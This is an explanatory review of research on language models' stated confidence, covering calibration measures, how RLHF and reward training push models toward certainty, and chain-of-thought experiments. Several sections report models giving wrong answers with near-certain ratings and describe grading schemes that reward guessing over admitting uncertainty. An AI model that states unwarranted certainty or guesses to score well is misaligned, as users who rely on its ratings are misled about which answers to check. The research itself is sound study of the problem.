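# Does asking a language model to explain or guess improve its stated confidence, and does RLHF make models sound certain?

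## What it means for stated confidence to track errors

A language model can rate its own certainty about an answer, with a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "very likely". Researchers call this rating verbalized or stated confidence. It could help people who cannot check every answer decide which ones to check. But models often give right and wrong answers much the same high rating. Researchers have studied whether the way developers train models causes this, and whether users can fix it by wording their requests differently.

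Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" with 95% confidence. The capital is Canberra, but a user who didn't know that would probably not check. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studies confident errors like this one. A single such error is little evidence that the model's stated confidence is unreliable, since answers given at 95% should still be wrong one time in twenty. Stated confidence fails to track errors when far more than one in twenty of the 95% answers are wrong, or when wrong answers get the same 95% as right ones.

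Do the ratings track errors better if the user asks for an explanation, permits a guess, or asks a yes/no question about the answer? And does training on human preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), make models state high certainty by default? The two questions are related because if training pushes every rating towards the top of the scale, a better-worded request can help less.

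### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, surveyed 53 publications and found that 61% of the methods use numbers, which are easy to extract and score. A phrase reads more naturally but must be converted into a probability, and people disagree on which one. In the studies of human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%.

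Token probability comes from the model's output distribution, whatever the text says. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so researchers often take the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out a deeper problem in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, which is that this probability applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. Ten paraphrases of a fact may each have a low probability even though the model favours the fact overall. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, but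 the result still depends on where in the prompt one reads the score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), switching between a bare prompt and a "Guess:" slot can change whether token probability or stated confidence looks better. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and reads the probability of the word "True".

Sampled agreement estimates confidence by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers match. It works on closed models whose developers do not release token probabilities. The estimate is coarse, since three samples can yield only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it fails when a model repeats a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on several questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, every sample in every run gave the same wrong answer.

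These signals can disagree because token probability and sampled agreement both depend on how the model spreads probability over possible answers, while the stated number is text the model usually writes after the answer. Nothing in the procedure forces that number to match the spread. A model can give answer A at 100% and, on a second try, answer B at 95%. Zhao and colleagues traced inflated ratings in two small models to a compact set of components in the middle and late layers. Mostly the same components inflated ratings on three different question sets, and they responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

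Even two measures of stated confidence can disagree. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, and in 80% when it answered with a number. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats. The models' confidence ratings from 0 to 100 barely correlated with their choices among five verbal labels (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). The third format was a wager that gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with a real confidence of 90% should never pass. Yet the models passed in 27% of the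 13,121 responses, out of 15,000, where they gave a confidence of 90 or more.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Here *c* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated when Pr(*y* = 1 | *c*) = *c*, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

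The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

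$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so subtracting twenty points from every rating doesn't change it.

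Take ten answers, of which six are right, and three models that differ only in how they rate them.

| | Rating of the six right answers | Rating of the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The six right answers have a gap of 0.10 and the four wrong ones a gap of 0.60, so model B's ECE is also 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30. But a user who checks every model B answer with confidence below 0.75 will catch every error, while model A's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

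Model C states its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, so its ECE is perfect, but its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has no calibration error. A lower ECE alone therefore does not show that ratings track errors. A new prompt that takes a model from A to C corrects its average confidence but does not help a user find the mistakes.

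The Brier score picks up both properties, and a standard decomposition shows how:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33 for model A and 0.15 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.15 for model B. Model B has worse reliability than model A but better resolution.

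Real data can show the same trade-off. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sampled agreement (an ECE of 0.033 against 0.068). But sampled agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated ratings clustered near the overall accuracy, as model C's do. They also seem to have been rescaled first, so the low ECE is little evidence of how well calibrated the raw ratings were.

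Some tested models also resemble Model A. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a small model that reads images. Its average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in each of the 19 test conditions, including one with poor light where it was right 22% of the time. Larger models can behave similarly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 questions about financial documents to several commercial models, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100, with a mean of 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more, and 95% of the answers it rated 90 or above were right, against 65% of the 20 it rated between 80 and 89. This is a small test by one company's researcher, but it suggests that current models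 differ in how well their stated confidence tracks errors.

### Why numbers from different papers do not line up

Ranking prompts or models by ECE values collected from different papers does not work, because "ECE" refers to different quantities in those papers.

The choice of bins is one reason. With a single bin for everything above 50%, model B's ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.18 although no rating has changed, because its overconfidence on wrong answers partly cancels its underconfidence on right ones. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal state) had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins, about the same as stated confidence. With fifteen bins, the probe's ECE was 0.050, and it looked clearly worse than stated confidence.

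Some papers square the gaps before averaging them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an influential study of stated confidence, defines ECE this way. With squared gaps, model A scores 0.09 and model B 0.15, so A, which cannot separate its errors from its correct answers, now looks better than B, which separates them perfectly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, reports the square root of such an average, called the root-mean-square error. *Just Ask for Calibration* also reports an "AUC" that is easy to mistake for AUROC. It is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, and it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the ranking.

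Studies also differ in which answers get a confidence rating. Most collect a rating only for the answer the model chose. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models rate all four options of each question, and the four ratings add up to far more than 100%. Since one option in four is right, the average accuracy under this scheme is 25% no matter how good the model is at choosing.

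When a model states its confidence in phrases, its measured calibration depends heavily on how those phrases are translated into probabilities. Tian and colleagues tried both values from a survey of 123 people and the measured accuracy, on separate questions, of answers given with each phrase. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, switching from survey values to measured accuracy cut the ECE of GPT-3.5's phrases from 0.166 to 0.064. Much of that improvement comes from the translation. Comparisons within one paper, on the same questions and with the same formula, are much safer than comparisons across papers.

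All of these measures also depend on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong and the model is right, a well-founded 95% looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* when they checked answers to TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) audited a sample of 50 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had apparently got wrong. Three reference answers were faulty, and all three had counted as model errors. Sánchez saw the effect on a larger scale. In the harder version of that test, which hid the evidence among irrelevant files, 72% of the wrong answers carried a rating of 80 or more. When a provisional regrading accepted more answers as right, the share fell to about 50%.

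### The stages of training

Finding out whether RLHF makes models sound certain requires separating its effect from the effects of other stages of model development.

Training first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so there is some reason to expect its token probabilities to be well calibrated at this stage. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

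In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to reproduce example responses, which can already shape how certain it sounds. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in four public SFT datasets. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, though many phrases were ambiguous. SFT can also train a model to state how confident it is. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions to state its measured accuracy on each type of question as its confidence. Its stated confidence stayed moderately well calibrated on new types of question. The researchers believed this was the first time a model had stated calibrated confidence in its own answers in words.

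In RLHF, which comes next, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods change what the language model is trained to do. Tian and colleagues note that the RLHF objective favours putting probability on the most preferred answers over matching how often each answer occurs.

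Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check sets the reward, for example by comparing the model's answer with the known solution to a math problem. In its basic form, this method gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, so it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model mixes the effects of all these stages, and only versions saved just before and just after RLHF can isolate its effect. Developers seldom publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

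## What theory predicts about training and about explaining

Since developers publish so few calibration measurements, it helps to know what each stage of training should do to a model's confidence in principle. A base model learns by minimizing log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that text of a certain kind continues with A in a share *p* of cases and with B in the rest, and that the model gives A the probability *q*. Its average loss is

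$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this function, −*p*/*q* + (1−*p*)/(1−*q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*, where the function is at its minimum. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. If *p* is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for a model that gives A a probability of 70%, 0.91 for one that gives it 94.5%, and infinite for one that gives it 100%.

No real model reaches the minimum loss for every kind of text, but a model can be calibrated without doing so. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. They multiply those probabilities by a factor *s* and rescale everything to add up to one. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss equals the gap between the share of probability the model puts on those texts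 and their share of the real data. If there is a gap, a small change in *s* would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should already have learned it.

This kind of calibration doesn't stop a base model from stating falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the days of the year, then states one of them as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

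### How a reward changes the probabilities

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximize average reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Similarly, a student who thinks "yes" is 70% likely, and who gets a point for each right answer, should write "yes" every time, so those answers don't show that the student is 100% confident.

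In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a coefficient β. For a fixed question, training then looks for the distribution π over responses *y* that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

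*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(*y*), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on *y* into one constant *Z*, gives

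$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. *Z* cancels when we compare any two answers, so the new odds between them are the old odds times exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The original odds of A are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The reward difference multiplies them by e², about 7.39, so the new odds are about 17.2. A's new probability is therefore 17.2/18.2, or about 94.5%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it would be more than 99.99%, and with a stronger one (β = 2), about 79%. If the two answers had the same reward, A would stay at 70%.

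Whether 94.5% is too high depends on what the reward favours. On 100 questions like this one, if the reference model is calibrated, its likelier answer, A, is right 70 times. If the reward favours A every time, the model ends up giving 94.5% to answers that are right 70% of the time. But if the reward favours the right answer every time, A rises to 94.5% on the 70 questions where it is right, and B rises from 30% to 76% on the other 30. The model's preferred answer is then right on all 100 questions, at an average probability of 89%, so the model is underconfident on these questions. The formula therefore predicts overconfidence only if the reward favours some answers more strongly than their chance of being right justifies.

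Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.5 then counts as evidence of about 7.4 to 1 for answer A. If raters had evidence that strong, 94.5% would be the correct probability for A. Standard training doesn't ensure that they do, because raters' preferences also reflect the tone, length and layout of responses, and β sets how much reward is needed to justify moving away from the reference model.

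Rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right avoid the problem of tone, but training on them can raise agreement between sampled answers simply by making the model repeat itself. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to right answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In a toy case with five possible outputs, the three valid ones rise from 10%, 22% and 18% to 20%, 44% and 36%. But a real model can reach only some distributions, and a small β favours whichever of those has the fewest errors. In the toy case, a distribution that is 98% valid but puts 88% on a single output then scores higher than one that is 93% valid and otherwise close to the ideal.

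The formula describes the optimum, but training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping early at a given distance from the reference model. Some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to concentrate comes from maximizing average reward, and the penalty only opposes it. The direction of the effect is therefore a firmer prediction than any particular number, such as 94.5%.

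### Why a stated number is a separate matter

Everything so far concerns token probabilities. When a model states its confidence, it draws the number from a different distribution, over strings such as "70%", "90%" and "95%". Pretraining pushes that distribution towards the numbers writers use in similar contexts. Those numbers reflect the writers' confidence, so there is no particular reason for them to match the model's accuracy.

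The reward formula also applies to these strings. If a response ending in "95%" gets a reward 1 point higher than the same response ending in "70%", then at β = 0.5 training multiplies the odds of "95%" over "70%" by 7.4, whether or not the answer is right. Reward models that score high confidence ratings more favorably would have this effect.

A model's stated confidence should be calibrated only if training rewards it for stating an accurate number. One way to do this is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence *c* from the reward, as in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1−*c*)² + (1−*p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* = *p*. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a similar incentive by fine-tuning it with its measured accuracy as the target for each number. So RLHF could, in principle, distort a model's token probabilities while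 its stated numbers stayed well calibrated, or the other way round.

### Why tests reward a guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

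Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A tester can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* by setting the penalty for a wrong answer to *L* = *t*/(1−*t*). Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The preprint misprints the 3 as 2.) Awarding *t* points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

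Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a guess may still score better than "I don't know".

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, scoring about −5 per hundred questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

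A method that reduces errors can therefore make a model look worse on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also right answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt can remove this conflict.

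The derivation is sound, but it is less clear how much it explains about real models. A grading rule affects a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train on such a rule directly. The influence of public leaderboards is harder to establish, and the preprint's experiments change prompts and scoring, not training. Developers can also release a model that often declines to answer despite the incentive to guess, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. And according to the preprint, RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of false claim, such as conspiracy theories.

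The argument also has little bearing on stated confidence, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score when a test checks only the answer. It implies that models will say "I don't know" less often, but concluding that their confidence ratings will rise requires a further assumption.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and abstain are crude categories. The categories leave no room for "I would guess", and they treat a made-up acronym the same as a made-up elevator capacity limit, though the false limit could hurt someone. Users also rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold is less like ordinary use.

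### When a base model should be calibrated over meanings

Log loss calibrates a model over tokens, but users care about the answer, which is the same whether the model writes "Paris" or "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of when calibration over tokens carries over to answers. They measure confidence by a form of sampled agreement, in which they draw 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer.

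Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its log loss by about 0.02 per question, in the units used above, by shifting probability away from every phrasing of its most probable answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any easy improvements, which they support with partial results but do not prove.

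The adjustment has to be easy for the model to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must start adjusting at the first token. To do that, it must predict how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it writes anything, but it doesn't have to predict whether "Paris" is correct. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated over meanings when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

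A chain of thought breaks this condition. On a hard math problem, the model usually can't tell what its final answer will be until it has worked through the steps, which is also why the steps are useful. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't minimize log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't imply that they must damage it.

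Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models with "instruct" models, which have been through post-training, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, a chain of thought.

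| Model | Short phrase or full sentence | Chain of thought (math only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K (grade-school problems), overconfident on OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition problems) |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with fewer than one billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The same models became miscalibrated on math when they reasoned before answering, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration.

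Reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 chains reached a different one. If 60% of the chains agree on an answer and that answer is right nearly every time, the measured confidence is 60% and the accuracy is close to 100%. The model makes different mistakes in different chains, so the right answer still gets the most votes.

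Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, but the evidence comes from one model family and one DPO run, and RLHF might have a different effect.

A more direct test of the mechanism used five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. The researchers trained a small add-on to each model to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on imitated the answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on did worst on chain-of-thought answers and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and both also had high calibration error. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but few other explanations would predict the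 pattern.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results make it plausible that a base model has usable information about its own uncertainty before it answers. Their paper doesn't cover stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model can express that information as a number.

### Two predictions about explaining

Two plausible accounts make different predictions about what happens when a user asks a model to explain its answer before it rates its confidence.

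On one account, explaining an answer can give a model evidence it didn't have when it first read the question, because it can use what it has written as input for what it writes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking two models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter, and correctly counted one. Models read this word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so spelling it out gives them the individual letters. If explanations work like this, a failed check or a contradiction should appear more often when the answer is wrong, and the model should then state lower confidence.

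On the other account, the explanation commits the model to its first guess. Once the model has written "Sydney", it predicts text that would plausibly come next, and the text after a claim usually supports it. The model then gives its rating after reading several sentences in favour of Sydney. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a related idea, "snowballing effects", among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers proposed. If this account is right, explaining should raise the ratings of right and wrong answers alike.

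Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Let *a* be the answer and *e* the explanation. The odds that the answer is right should change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid a, e)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid a, e)} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid a)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid a)} \times \frac{P(e \mid a, \text{right})}{P(e \mid a, \text{wrong})}$$

If a model is 70% confident in an answer, an explanation that is twice as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one should raise its confidence to about 82%. An explanation that is half as likely should lower it to about 54%. If the model would write an equally persuasive explanation either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its confidence should stay at 70%, so a rise to 95% would wrongly count the explanation's fluency as evidence.

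An experiment can distinguish these accounts by measuring the ratings of wrong answers separately. If explanations supply evidence, ratings of wrong answers should fall relative to ratings of right ones, and AUROC should rise. If explanations mainly commit the model to its answer, ratings of wrong answers should rise, and AUROC should stay flat or fall. Reasoning can improve the answers without improving the ratings, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the ratings are better. Better answers alone can also lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

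The order of the explanation and the answer should also matter. An explanation written after the answer can change only the confidence rating, so the risk of commitment seems greater than when the model reasons first and can still change its answer. Reasoning first doesn't remove the risk, since a chain of thought can settle on a guess in its opening lines and spend the rest justifying it. The model also rates its answer after a single chain. In the GSM8K experiments, much of the evidence about uncertainty came from how often different chains disagreed, which a single chain can't show.

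## Experiments that ask a model to explain before it rates its confidence

Most chat models of 2023 and 2024 wrote out their reasoning only if the prompt asked for it, so researchers could test the effect of explaining by asking the same questions with and without that request. An explanation can make a model right more often, raise or lower its average confidence, or improve how well its ratings rank right answers above wrong ones. Either of the first two changes alone can lower ECE, so researchers have to measure the ranking separately.

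### Why the choice of control matters

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested the chat models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They sampled 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and used all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

Their one-stage prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct in one reply. Their two-stage prompt asked for the guess first and the probability in the next turn. To test explanations, they changed the first turn of the two-stage prompt so that the model explained its thinking step by step before guessing. The model then gave the probability that its guess was correct, with the explanation still in the conversation. They reported these results only for GPT-3.5.

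| Prompt | TriviaQA: ECE, Brier | SciQ: ECE, Brier | TruthfulQA: ECE, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and rating together | 0.068, 0.138 | 0.234, 0.214 | 0.389, 0.322 |
| Guess, then rating | 0.131, 0.148 | 0.340, 0.268 | 0.431, 0.282 |
| Explanation and guess, then rating | 0.110, 0.168 | 0.323, 0.296 | 0.419, 0.292 |

The Brier scores follow a correction called temperature scaling, which fits a single number β on a fifth of the questions and uses it to adjust every rating *c*:

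$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c^{\beta}}{c^{\beta} + (1-c)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.5, for example, a rating of 95% becomes 81% and a rating of 80% becomes 67%. The correction keeps the ratings in the same order but removes much of a model's general overconfidence, so the corrected Brier score depends more on whether the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

The matched control is the two-stage prompt without an explanation, because it differs only in the explanation. Compared with that control, explaining slightly lowered ECE on all three question sets but worsened the corrected Brier score on all three. Explaining gave a higher ECE than the one-stage prompt, but most of that increase seems to come from moving the rating to a separate turn. On TriviaQA, that move alone nearly doubled the ECE.

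The results don't include the accuracy of each prompt, so we can't easily tell why ECE fell. GPT-3.5 may just have answered a few more questions correctly. A change in accuracy could also have affected the Brier score, which depends partly on the share of right answers. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered doesn't make the cause clear either, since it fell on TriviaQA (0.855 to 0.830), barely changed on SciQ (0.677 to 0.683) and rose on TruthfulQA (0.483 to 0.551).

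Tian and colleagues also tried asking for the explanation, guess and rating in one reply, and asking for the explanation after the guess, just before the rating. Neither version consistently lowered ECE. Asking for several guesses lowered it much more. These were weak tests of explaining, because the template asked for a one-sentence explanation and the questions mostly tested recall, where working through steps adds little.

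### Better answers with much the same ratings

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) included problems where working through steps matters a great deal. The baseline prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 and told the model not to explain. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis first. The table gives GPT-3.5's results without and with the analysis.

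| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 28% → 80% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 94% → 90% | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Date problems | 47% → 73% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 95% → 96% | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 66% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 92% → 90% | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Professional law | 46% → 52% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90% → 89% | 0.50 → 0.49 |
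| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 90% → 91% | 0.55 → 0.56 |

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. That sum hardly changed on any of the five datasets, which fits Xiong and colleagues' observation that the ratings stayed between 80% and 100%. On GSM8K, ECE fell by 56 points mainly because GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 52 points. On business ethics, its accuracy fell by 6 points and its ECE rose by 7.

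The models' stated confidence did not get better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC across the five sets fell from 0.58 to 0.55, and it fell most on math and dates, where accuracy had risen most. Reasoning may have removed the errors that were easiest to detect and left the harder ones.

The paper also gives the baseline AUROC on dates as 0.65 in one table and 0.57 in another, so the drop on dates may not be real. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting lowered AUROC by a median of about 2%, which also suggests that any loss is small.

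With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and rated every answer 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, but its identical ratings couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The older GPT-3's ratings were also near chance at this after it explained its answers, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on all five datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

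Xiong and colleagues also asked the model to rate its confidence in each step of the solution, then multiplied the ratings. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, so this method spreads out ratings that would otherwise bunch near the top. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, it raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60, mostly because AUROC on dates rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Average ECE barely changed, but on GSM8K it rose from 0.10 to 0.22. Multiplying also gives longer solutions lower ratings, so some of the better ranking may reflect the number of steps rather than doubt about any particular step.

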